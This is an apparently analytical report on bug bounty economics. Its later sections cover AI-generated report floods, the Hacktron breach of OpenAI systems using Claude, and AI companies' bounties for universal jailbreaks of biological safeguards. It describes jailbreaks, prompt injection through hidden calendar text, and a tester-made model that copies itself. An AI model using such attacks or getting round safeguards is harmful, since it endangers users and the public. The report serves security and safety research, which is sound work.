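Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing researchers into two types. Professionals earn a good part of their income from bounties and move to the programs that pay best. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product, or look for one as a hobby. They need enough money to justify writing a report, but paying more than that doesn't lead them to find more flaws. Most participants are incidental, so a large raise can bring in many more reports from professionals while leaving the total number almost unchanged.

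A small share of participants also earns much of the money in other programmes. The research that Trail of Bits reviewed covered 61 programmes on HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties for other firms, and one at Facebook. The 7 percent of participants who had sold at least ten bugs received 39 percent of the bounties. Even the six most productive people on HackerOne averaged only $16,544 a year, so they were probably professionals with other jobs. Ellis and co-authors recommend paying a person more for each successive valid report, and giving proven researchers grants that they keep even if they find nothing. These grants are push funding, which is safer for a sponsor once it knows which researchers are good.

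The top researchers who joined Google's programme may have left other companies' programmes to do so, since Wang and colleagues know of no large competing programme that raised its rewards in the same months. If so, Google learned of flaws in its own products while flaws elsewhere went unreported. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so the larger rewards could have added much less to software security as a whole than to Google's.

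### Why the HackerOne figures look so low

Before the Google study, the best-known estimate of how researchers respond to money came from Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*. They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which included more than 50,000 valid reports, and estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme. In their main regression, a 10 percent larger bounty goes with about 0.08 more valid reports a month. That is 2 percent of the median programme's four reports a month, which implies an elasticity of 0.2.

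They concluded that researchers work largely for experience, reputation or the public good, and that small companies can therefore run useful bounties without paying much. This finding benefits HackerOne, which sells its services to such companies and employed one of the two authors, but it may still be right. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, which used public data on 212 HackerOne programmes, also found hardly any relationship between a programme's average bounty and the number of reports it received.

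The estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because they had no data on severity. Suppose a company that has fixed its simple flaws receives two difficult reports a month and pays $5,000 for each, while a company with a sloppy website receives ten easy ones and pays $200 for each. Comparing the two would suggest that high pay discourages reports. Sridhar and Ng reduce this problem in one version by comparing each programme only with itself over time, but even within one programme the average bounty rises when the flaws get harder. Their more elaborate statistical methods correct other variables, such as the time a company takes to resolve reports, but not the bounty.

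Even so, their result is consistent with Google's, because both studies find an elasticity of about 0.2 when they count all valid flaws. Google's high elasticities are for valuable flaws, which are too few to affect the total much. HackerOne's programme managers also told Sridhar and Ng that novices care least about price, while the best researchers have other opportunities and care more. Their impression fits how Google's professionals behaved.

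*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) interprets the HackerOne estimate as showing that researchers care about reputation and not about the bounty. That could be roughly true of incidental researchers, but it is surely too strong a claim about the people who find flaws in Google's most sensitive systems.

Both studies suggest that a company should pay generously for the flaws it most fears and only moderately for the rest. They also suggest that it should keep changing the software that researchers can test. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile for age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th percentile, a large difference given that the median is four. Opening more of the company's software to researchers may offset this.

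### Are bounties cheaper than staff?

The usual case for a bounty is that it costs less than employing people to find the same flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over three years, Chrome's bounty paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws and Firefox's paid $570,000 for 190. Flaws reported through the bounties made up 28 percent of the repaired flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's.

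According to SecurityWeek's report on the study, *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, Chrome's bounty programme cost $485 a day and Firefox's cost $658, each about as much as one member of a browser security team. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most prolific internal researcher found 263.

This comparison makes bounties look cheaper than they are, because the daily cost covers rewards but not the hours that staff spend on triage. An employee may also do work that no bounty pays for, such as reviewing a design before anyone writes the code. Most of the repaired flaws did not come through the bounties, so neither browser could have relied on bounties alone.

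For ordinary companies the saving is less clear. Walshe and Simpson put the average cost of a HackerOne programme at about $84,000 a year, against $65,133 to hire one more software engineer in London. The average programme receives 156 valid reports a year, at less than $540 each, and they expect 13 of these to be critical. But they give an average payment of $7,924 for a critical flaw, so 13 would cost about $103,000, more than the whole programme. The severity figures come from reports that companies chose to disclose, which are probably not typical, so the average programme may well find fewer than 13 critical flaws.

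Sridhar and Ng note that such estimates leave out HackerOne's subscription fees, programme management and the work of sifting through reports. When 95 percent of submissions earn nothing, sifting can be a large part of the cost. Trail of Bits concludes that a company would do better to hire consultants, but it is a consultancy and has a financial interest in that conclusion.

A bounty is easier to justify if outsiders find flaws that staff would miss. Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders and staff report different kinds of flaws in Chromium. Internal reports most often described a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the program had released it. About 79 percent of outsiders' reports concerned released versions, compared with 50 percent of internal ones. These differences are good evidence that the two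 groups complement each other, but they do not prove that the bounty uncovered flaws that Google would otherwise have missed. Google's staff might have found many of them later, or might have left those areas to outsiders because the bounty existed. Wang and colleagues call it a major open question whether Google's own processes would have found the high-value flaws that outsiders reported.

### Repairs, attacks and in-house work

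There is some evidence on how quickly developers repair flaws, but almost none on whether bounties speed up repairs. In Atefi and colleagues' data, flaws in released versions took an average of 81 days to repair in Chromium and 74 days in Firefox, including flaws the developers found themselves. On HackerOne, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days. According to Walshe and Simpson, companies there meet the platform's deadlines for answering and triaging reports 97 percent of the time on average, but this figure doesn't measure how quickly they repair flaws.

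A larger reward could slow repairs down. Sridhar and Ng assume that a surge of valid reports will overwhelm a company's security team and make reports take longer to resolve, so they correct for this in their analysis. Testing the assumption would require comparing repair times before and after a rise in rewards, which Google could do with its existing records.

Fixing a flaw prevents harm only if attackers would have used it. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. The Firefox flaws were most often in a component that outsiders rarely reported on. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that companies should consider real attacks as well as severity when they set rewards.

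Direct evidence on whether bounties reduce breaches is mixed. Zhou and Hui count 71 major data breaches at firms without bounties in 2019 and 97 during the COVID-19 outbreak, while the count at firms with bounties fell from nine to eight. Firms with bounties are often large technology companies with strong security teams, so bounties may not explain the difference. A working paper, *Does the Outsider Help?*, finds that breaches increased after firms adopted a bounty, except at highly risk-averse firms. It attributes the increase to bounties attracting malicious hackers as well as helpful ones. But firms may also adopt a bounty because they know their systems are weak, or get better at noticing breaches afterward.

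A company might also cut back its own testing once outsiders do some of it. In Zhou and Hui's theoretical model, a firm chooses how hard to search for flaws and how much to pay outsiders for finding them. A bounty improves security, partly because some hackers report flaws they would otherwise have exploited. But the firm's mix of rewards and in-house work can fall short of what is best for society, and fines for breaches or subsidies for bounties may make the mix worse.

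The best field evidence comes from a study of volunteers. In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and HackerOne began paying for security flaws found in several widely used programs, including the programming language Python. Python's official maintainers did not claim the rewards, because of the conflict of interest. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) compares these maintainers with those of Java, which the bounty did not cover, from 2012 to 2019.

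After the bounty began, the number of bugs that Python's maintainers reported fell relative to the number for Java's maintainers. So did the number of improvements they proposed, although the bounty didn't cover improvements. The total number of improvements proposed for Python fell too. Zhou and colleagues think that looking for bugs had taught the maintainers how Python could be better, so they learned less when outsiders made bugs harder to find. The researchers found no decline in the quality of the maintainers' work, and they count the scarcity of bugs as a gain for security.

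The study compares only two communities, so something else about Python could explain part of the difference, although Zhou and colleagues test several other explanations. Volunteers may also behave differently from a company's paid testers. Still, an AI developer could suffer a similar loss if its safety staff stopped attacking their own models because outsiders were doing it. The staff would have the outsiders' reports, but less of the understanding that helps people design a safer model.

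A program's design can do more for its security than any number of bug reports. Finifter and colleagues counted far more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome and attribute this to a difference in architecture. Chrome restricted the privileges of the code that handles web pages, so a mistake there was less likely to give an attacker control of the computer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, paid outsiders a flat $3,000 for each flaw they found, but only Mozilla could decide to redesign the browser.

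## What happens to bug bounties when AI finds the bugs and writes the reports?

Companies rejected most bounty reports long before AI could write them. Anyone can now ask a language model to search a program for flaws and write up the result, and the report may look professional even when the flaw does not exist. The same models also find real and serious flaws for much less than a skilled person would charge. A company with a bounty can therefore expect more reports, both good and bad, and somebody has to check them to tell which are which.

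### The flood and the new entry rules

The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Oyama, Kamba and Ota describe the case in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. Daniel Stenberg, one of the maintainers, had acknowledged months earlier that even a smaller reward would deter some highly skilled professionals, so they knew that ending the bounty could reduce the number of good reports as well as bad ones.

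Bugcrowd, which hosts bounties for other companies, reported that its queue grew by 334 percent in three weeks. It gave this figure while announcing stricter rules, and the figure doesn't show how many of the extra reports were worthless. But the effect on triage could be severe. Suppose a company receives 100 reports a month, of which five are valid, and spends two hours checking each report. It then spends 40 hours for every valid flaw. If the number of reports grows by 334 percent and the number of valid ones stays the same, that rises to about 174 hours.

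Oyama and colleagues list the rules that programmes have adopted:

| Programme or platform | Rule |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Researchers must supply a working demonstration of each flaw and keep more strictly to the systems the programme covers |
| Immunefi | New researchers may send one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns a payment |
| Cantina | Researchers pay a deposit with each report, which Cantina keeps if the report is spam or low-effort AI output |
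| Code4rena | The number of reports a researcher may send depends on her record of valid ones |
| Bugcrowd | People who send weak reports in bulk face a permanent ban |
| Node.js, on HackerOne | New researchers without a record may not send reports at all |

Not every such rule is a response to AI. Since July 2023, another platform, Sherlock, has withheld payment from researchers with too few valid reports. But the rules have kept getting stricter. GitHub introduced its proof requirement in May 2026, and by July it had split its bounty into public and private schemes, as Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

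A deposit might work by making spam unprofitable. Suppose a programme pays $500 for a valid report, and a spammer's AI-written reports each have a 1 percent chance of passing. Without a deposit, each report earns $5 on average and costs almost nothing to produce, so the spammer sends as many as possible. With a $10 deposit that the platform keeps 99 times out of 100, each report loses about $4.90 on average. A careful researcher who is wrong gets her deposit back, as long as the platform recognises that she acted in good faith.

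All these rules can also keep out people with useful reports. A deposit is harder to pay for a researcher without an ordinary bank account. A newcomer whose AI tool finds ten real flaws in a day may need ten days to report them to Immunefi. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys that had leaked, but triagers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that the keys could be used to do damage. GitGuardian would have had to carry out an attack to supply that proof.

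### A race between researchers and attackers

The people who exploit flaws don't have to follow these rules. To work out what that means for a company, Oyama and colleagues extend a 2024 model by Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang.

In the original model, a company first decides when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Researchers and attackers see these decisions and then choose how hard to search. Expert researchers can look for severe flaws, while less skilled researchers look only for minor flaws. Attackers look only for severe flaws because minor flaws are worth almost nothing to them. If a researcher finds a severe flaw first, the company pays the bounty. If an attacker finds it first, the company suffers a breach and then repairs the flaw, so researchers can no longer earn a bounty for it.

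Suppose there are n experts who each search with effort a, and m attackers who each search with effort b, and let s stand for n + m. An expert's chance of being the first to find a particular severe flaw is

(s − 1)a / (s[(n − 1)a + mb]).

If everyone searches equally hard, this equals 1/s, and it rises when she works harder and falls when her rivals do. She weighs the bounty and the boost to her reputation against the cost of her effort, which grows with the square of the effort. An attacker weighs the profit from a break-in against the same kind of cost.

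Gal-Or and co-authors conclude that when the bounty for severe flaws is larger, researchers win more of these races and attackers win fewer. They also find that a company that sets its bounties well earns more with a programme than without one. However, they assume that processing reports costs the company nothing, which is hard to defend after the flood of AI-written reports.

Oyama and colleagues add a triage cost proportional to researchers' total search effort. They also add a participation cost for the trouble of writing a proof, paying a deposit or waiting for a cap to lift. Researchers join until the expected gain just covers this participation cost. Attackers avoid this cost because they never submit a report.

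### When lower triage costs make up for more breaches

In the paper's main example, ten attackers compete with about 26 experts. A new rule raises the cost of taking part by 36 percent, and the number of experts drops to about nine. Those who remain search 17 percent harder because they have fewer rivals, but the experts' total search effort still falls by 60 percent.

The paper's equations imply that attackers are the first to find 58 percent of the remaining severe flaws before the rule and 81 percent after it. The expected damage from breaches rises from 8.6 to 12.2, in the model's units of cost. Bounty payments fall from 4.5 to 2.1, which offsets part of that increase but still leaves the company about 1.2 worse off, before counting triage.

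Whether the rule pays for itself then depends on the triage burden, meaning the cost of processing the reports that one unit of searching produces:

| Triage burden | Company's cost before the rule | Cost after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | up 1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | up 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | down 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 18.65 | 16.48 | down 2.17 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | down 3.28 |

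The extra damage from breaches is the same in every row, but the saving on triage grows with the burden. The two cancel out at a burden of about 0.211. Below that level, the extra damage is greater than what a company saves on bounties and triage.

A breach costs 30 units in this example. If it cost 10, the rule would start to help at a burden of 0.118. If it cost 100, that threshold would be 0.849, and the rule would help only by driving every researcher away, because the programme would by then cost more than having none. Companies with the most to lose from a breach should therefore be the most reluctant to put up barriers.

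Platform operators could easily miss this harm because success per researcher improves while the software becomes less safe. Each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7 to 2.3 percent.

### The assumptions behind the result

The model contains no worthless reports. It assumes that every report comes from real searching and costs the same to process, whereas in practice triagers can dismiss obvious nonsense much faster than they can verify a real flaw. Oyama and colleagues admit that the model therefore leaves out the rules' main benefit, which is deterring nonsense. The table shows what happens when a rule drives away capable people, but a company still has to weigh that harm against the spam the rule stops.

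The attackers in the example are also implausibly successful. In practice, attackers exploit only a few percent of the flaws that become public. When Oyama and colleagues adjust profits so that attackers reach between 5 and 50 percent of severe flaws first, the break-even burden falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. A rule that slightly hurts the company at a burden of 0.2 in the table would then help it. Attackers may find flaws without visibly exploiting them, so the true break-even burden could be higher than this adjustment suggests.

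Losing some researchers does less harm if attackers mostly find flaws that researchers would have missed anyway. Oyama and colleagues cite estimates from the research organisation RAND that the chance of two parties finding the same flaw is below 1 percent over ninety days but about 40 percent over fourteen years. A race between researchers and attackers to find the same flaw is therefore more realistic for old software that stays in use than for a product that changes every month.

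Finally, the table applies only to a company that leaves its bounty unchanged. A company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the rule in the main example, because it could have reduced the number of researchers by paying less. At a triage burden of 0.2, it would respond to the rule by raising its bounty from 17.3 to 19.7, keep 42 percent of its researchers and still be worse off. However, this holds only if a lower bounty reduces the number of reports, and the increase in reports came from better AI tools, not higher bounties. People who can produce reports with almost no effort may keep sending them after a cut that deters professionals.

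The inputs are too uncertain for any company to use 0.211 as a target. The model is more useful as the basis for a test that a company can apply to its own records. Attackers can exploit at most as many additional flaws as researchers stop reporting, so a rule has helped if it saves more than the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the cost of a breach. Suppose a rule saves $300,000 a year and the company receives two fewer such reports. If a breach costs $100,000, the company has gained, because the two flaws could have cost it at most $200,000. At $5 million per breach, the test is inconclusive, because nobody knows whether attackers found those flaws.

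A company would take too long to find the answer by waiting for breaches. In the main example, it would need to observe at least 112 breaches to detect the increase reliably, but only 13 reports to detect the fall in reporting.

A filter that removed only worthless reports would save time on triage without driving useful researchers away. But if a filter often rejects good reports, researchers will stop sending them, which is the same effect as a deposit or a cap.

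### The Hacktron case

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm, used Anthropic's Claude models to get into OpenAI's systems. They reached employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems, Earned ₹6.27 Lakh*. The researchers said it took less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). Kanchwala cites a Wall Street Journal report that they spent under $3,000 on AI.

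One of the researchers wrote in a post on X, which Kanchwala reproduces, "OpenAI awarded us $6,500." The post also says that OpenAI fixed the problem on its side about 14 hours after the first report. Another company, whose software was involved, received its report on a Saturday and had a fix on the Monday. The researchers say they proved that they had access without exploring further.

After paying for the AI, the three of them kept at least $3,500 of the reward. Someone willing to steal the code could surely have made far more, so the bounty alone can't explain why they reported the bug. They may be honest, and a small security firm also gains a great deal from the publicity. In early November OpenAI announced that Hacktron would test how safely its systems connect to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

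OpenAI paid the team even though part of its testing fell outside the bounty's official scope. OpenAI could have applied the rules strictly and refused the reward, and a more cautious team might never have started. Companies have good reasons to limit scope, especially when a system belongs to someone else, but attackers can ignore those limits. GitHub's stricter enforcement of scope may therefore deter some of the most valuable reports along with the worst ones.

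### OpenAI raises its rewards

OpenAI announced larger security bounties at the start of November. News reports focused mostly on the maximum, which is $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. But OpenAI had already raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025).

The larger change was to ordinary rewards. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises OpenAI's announcement that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Reports with reliable proof earn more, as do researchers at the higher levels of a loyalty scheme. OpenAI will also set aside money for short campaigns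 on newly launched features.

These terms suit a company with too many reports to check. OpenAI says a reliable proof isolates the flaw and shows when an attacker can exploit it, which helps engineers fix it. The company pays extra for such a proof, which shifts some of the checking to the person who sends the report. The loyalty scheme gives proven researchers a reason to stay but, unlike Node.js's approach, doesn't keep newcomers out.

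Higher pay also makes spam more profitable. In the earlier example, a report with a 1 percent chance of earning $500 was worth $5 to a spammer. If the reward rises to $2,000, the same report is worth $20, and a $10 deposit no longer deters the spammer. Extra pay for good proof doesn't solve this, because a spammer hoping for the basic reward loses nothing by trying.

It isn't clear whether the Hacktron case led to the increase. OpenAI agreed to top up rewards it had paid in the 30 days before the announcement, but Hacktron had received its $6,500 by 18 September, too early to qualify. The new rewards have been in place for only a month, so it's too early to tell what reports they have attracted. Google's experience suggests that they may attract more reports about OpenAI's most sensitive systems without greatly increasing the total number of valid reports.

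### What a bounty buys when searching is cheap

AI also lowers attackers' cost of searching for bugs. Oyama and colleagues vary each side's search costs separately but not together. If AI cuts the cost of a given amount of searching to a quarter for everyone, their equations imply that researchers and attackers both search twice as hard, each side wins as often as before, and the same number of researchers take part. The company gets no additional protection, but its triage bill doubles. Entry rules become worthwhile at half the previous burden, about 0.106.

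This result assumes that somebody always finds each severe flaw. Real software contains flaws that might have stayed hidden for decades, and AI can find many of them. A company is safer if it fixes these flaws before attackers find them, but a company that can't keep up accumulates known flaws, many of which attackers with similar tools can probably find too.

The company can also run these models on its own code. In OpenAI's Defense Factory programme, engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and test repairs. If ten outsiders run the same model on the same public code, they will mostly find what the company could have found for the price of the computing, so a bounty for those flaws adds little. Outsiders are more useful when they try something the staff would not, such as combining weaknesses in systems that belong to different organisations, or using a rival's model,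 as Hacktron did.

Sponsors could respond by paying less for discovery and more for work that makes a flaw easier to repair, as DARPA did when it favoured patches in its AI Cyber Challenge. Paying for patches is riskier in an open bounty because a patch can break other features or add a new weakness, and maintainers have to review it. But a good patch with tests saves them more time than a good description of the problem.

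Open-source projects often have no money for either. A grant may help them more than a bounty, because their volunteers need help with the work that remains after someone finds a flaw. In June 2026 OpenAI launched Patch the Planet to help such projects deal with bugs, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page also advertises $1 billion in credits for people who defend computer systems. Credits pay for more searching and for draft repairs, but not for the time a volunteer spends deciding whether a draft is safe to use.

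Checking is harder still when the fault is in a model's behaviour. *URGENT*, a write-up on Bugcrowd's site, describes how the programmer Adam Uzonyi was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him detailed information that had not come from his account or files. The programme rated his report critical and paid $2,000. To judge a report like this, staff have to find out whether the model revealed another person's data or made up something plausible. They can't tell from the text of the answer, and asking the same question again may produce a different one.

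For a safety bounty, AI can also produce many reports that are correct but redundant. Suppose somebody finds a wording that gets past a model's safeguards and has another model write a thousand variations. Every variation works, but they may reveal only one weakness. A sponsor that pays for each working prompt would waste most of its money, while one that pays only for the first prompt that exploits each weakness has to decide which prompts exploit the same one. That is much harder to judge than whether two reports describe the same faulty line of code.

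Repair is also less straightforward. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it considered safety problems in models not to be separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It now also runs a safety bounty, which paid up to $7,500 at launch, the journalist Tom Quinn reported. A larger maximum might bring in better reports, but it won't make the model safer unless the company also has people who can work out why a safeguard failed and change it.

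Sponsors also can't always ask for the kind of proof that GitHub requires. A researcher may get a model to produce instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, but she can't follow them to show that they work. The sponsor has to pay biologists to judge the instructions, and an AI system that produces more of them only adds to the biologists' work.

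## What will AI companies pay outsiders to report, and on what terms?

AI companies mostly pay outsiders to report faults that resemble ordinary software flaws, such as a way to make an AI agent leak its user's files. (An agent is a model that takes actions for its user, such as browsing the web or sending email.) Anthropic and OpenAI also pay for universal jailbreaks of their biological safeguards. Most companies do not pay for ordinary jailbreaks or harmful answers, although these cause many of the failures that reach the news. The universal jailbreak programmes offer the largest safety rewards, but entrants must sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public learns only what the company decides to publish.

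### Larger rewards for narrower subjects

In 2022 OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest received 1,500 entries about problematic outputs, and a panel awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credit for using OpenAI's models, according to Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023). In April 2023 OpenAI opened a standing bounty for security flaws only, and most of its first payments were between $200 and $300, according to Fortune (2023).

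Google began to reward reports about its AI products later that year. In its announcement, which appears in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, Google described the change as part of carrying out the commitments it had made at the White House. Those commitments therefore seem to have had some influence on whether companies offered rewards, if not on what they did with the reports.

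By August 2024, Anthropic already had an invitation-only programme that paid for safety problems in its released models, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was therefore not quite right when it reported that month that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic's new programme paid for universal jailbreaks of safeguards that it had not yet released.

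Anthropic then held a public challenge, which HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes. It announced another private programme in May 2025, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) gives the terms. OpenAI has run similar programmes, including the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) that August and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) the following April. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

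| Date | Company | What a winning jailbreak had to do | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Get answers to a set of harmful questions in areas such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Pass all eight levels of a challenge about CBRN weapons and related content | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Get past unreleased safeguards against CBRN misuse | $25,000 |
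| August 2025 | OpenAI | Get answers to ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Get answers to five biological questions | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Pass a set biosafety test on the company's newest models | $50,000 |

The maximum rewards have risen, but they cover fewer kinds of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic included cybersecurity in its August 2024 programme but not in its 2025 programmes, and OpenAI included chemistry in its August 2025 questions but not in its April 2026 questions. Biology is a reasonable priority because a biological attack could kill a great many people, and a short list of questions makes judging easier.

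To pass OpenAI's test, an entrant must write one prompt that, in a new chat, gets answers to every question without triggering the company's moderation system. The more questions there are, the more universal the jailbreak has to be. A prompt with an 80 percent chance of working on each question, independently of the others, would pass a ten-question test about 11 percent of the time and a five-question test about 33 percent. OpenAI may have made the test easier when it halved the list, though the questions on the shorter list could be harder.

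Under the 2025 and April 2026 terms, OpenAI promised $25,000 only to the first person who passed. Anyone who passed later, even by a different method, could receive only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion. An ordinary bug bounty is more generous because it pays the first person to report each flaw. OpenAI's July announcement offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and does not repeat the rule that only the first person to pass is guaranteed the full award. OpenAI also made the programme permanent, so researchers no longer have to wait for a new contest with each model.

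Anthropic's safety policy lists a bounty with "substantial rewards" among the measures for meeting its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Having the bounty in the policy gives the company a reason to keep it going when money or staff time is short.

### The current programmes

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is the source for Anthropic's current maximum of $35,000 and for several details of Google's programme in the table below.

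| Programme | What qualifies | Who may enter | Top reward | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account bans | Anyone | $7,500 | The number of rewarded reports and the recent average payment |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set test | Approved applicants | $50,000 | Entrants sign an NDA |
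| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | New universal jailbreaks that get answers to set biological questions | Approved applicants and invited researchers | $35,000 | Entrants sign an NDA, but Anthropic has published results from earlier rounds |
| Google's AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of private data, theft of a model and similar effects | Anyone | $20,000, or $30,000 by another account | The total that Google has paid |

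OpenAI's safety bounty pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and OpenAI decides each amount. Its security bounty can pay up to $172,000 with bonuses, as Pogorelec reported. The safety bounty also covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about how OpenAI's models reason. A competitor might want that information, so this part of the bounty protects OpenAI more than its users. Rewards for reporting ways to evade account bans have a clearer link to safety, since a ban is one way to stop a person who keeps asking for help with a crime.

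Google probably pays for the harm an attack causes rather than the technique used. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are outside the programme's scope, but the forum post lists harmful actions caused by prompt injection among the faults that earn the most. For example, a report should qualify if it shows that hidden text in a calendar invitation can make Google's assistant unlock the recipient's front door, but probably not if the text only makes the assistant write something offensive. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google has admitted people found the scope of its earlier AI rewards unclear. It also gives the maximum reward as $30,000 rather than $20,000, probably because it includes bonuses.

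Other large developers offered less for safety reports in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, looked for bounties on universal jailbreaks. It found none at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, though these companies might still have paid for ordinary security flaws. Meta restricted its rewards to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. These companies' terms may have changed since. Microsoft has extended its bug bounty to all its products and to code written by other companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. However, the bounty may not cover jailbreaks of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which are different from flaws in its code.

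### What smaller companies accept

The best evidence on the rest of the industry comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The paper covers 264 AI companies from lists by the research firm Gartner, including model developers, makers of AI applications and suppliers of training tools. The researchers looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, on the main bounty platforms and in the standard file that many websites use to publish security contacts. Ninety-six companies, or 36 percent, had no reporting channel. The other 168 had at least a contact address, but only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

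Piao and colleagues classify 46 companies (17 percent) as proactive, meaning the companies explain which AI reports they accept. Another 115 (44 percent) are silent, with a policy that doesn't mention AI. The other 103 (39 percent) are restrictive because they reject AI reports or have no reporting channel.

If the restrictive label includes all 96 companies without a channel, as its definition implies, then only seven companies had a channel and rejected AI reports. Most companies in this group may never have considered whether to accept such reports. A researcher who finds a flaw in one of their products is much more likely to find nowhere to report it than to be refused. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI might also accept a report of an AI flaw that leaks customer data, because its ordinary security policy would cover the leak.

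The policies that discuss AI mostly welcome flaws with a familiar security consequence. The figures below show how often they accept each type:

| Type of flaw | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Violations of ordinary security goals, such as unauthorised access to data | 91% |
| Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers | 90% |
| Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail | 80% |
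| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact | 17% |

Some of these companies offer only thanks for the reports they accept. The figures also give a small application developer the same weight as OpenAI, so they show what a typical vendor does rather than how much of the world's AI use these policies cover.

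Piao and colleagues compared these policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They found 320 incidents up to the end of 2024 that involved 47 of the vendors they studied. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical flaws. Vendors tended to clarify their rules on a type of flaw after researchers had studied it and incidents had occurred.

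The mismatch is real, but the incident data probably exaggerate it. Journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, and they are far more likely to notice a chatbot's shocking answer than the quiet theft of a model. Some incidents also involve no flaw that an outsider could have reported for a reward. A bounty would add little when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in response to an honest question, because nobody attacked the system, the next user may get a sensible answer, and the company may already know that its model sometimes makes such mistakes. A bounty would add more if somebody found that a certain way of describing symptoms reliably produced the dangerous advice, but fewer than half of the policies that discuss AI accept reports of harmful output.

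### The 2023 case for safety bounties

Rethink Priorities made the case for safety bounties when the closest existing example was OpenAI's one-off feedback contest. It thought bounties could produce striking examples of AI going wrong, which might persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously, and could identify talented people for later work in red-teaming or auditing. It did not expect most individual reports to improve a model, but a large collection of them could show a developer which attacks people find easiest. Outside testers also have less reason than a company's employees to play down what they find.

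The ChatGPT Feedback Contest gave only weak support for this. One researcher who spoke to Rethink Priorities thought that OpenAI's staff had learned nothing important from the 1,500 entries, though they got more examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would have asked entrants for a set of examples that pointed to one underlying fault. The prizes were also small, so the contest is poor evidence of what skilled testers would do for $50,000.

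Rethink Priorities also warned that testers could leak sensitive details about the model or produce something harmful, such as a successful phishing campaign or a model that copies itself to other computers, much as research on dangerous viruses can create the thing it studies. It also warned that a company could use a bounty to keep evidence of risk from the public, because someone who would have explored the model anyway and published the results now has a financial reason to keep quiet.

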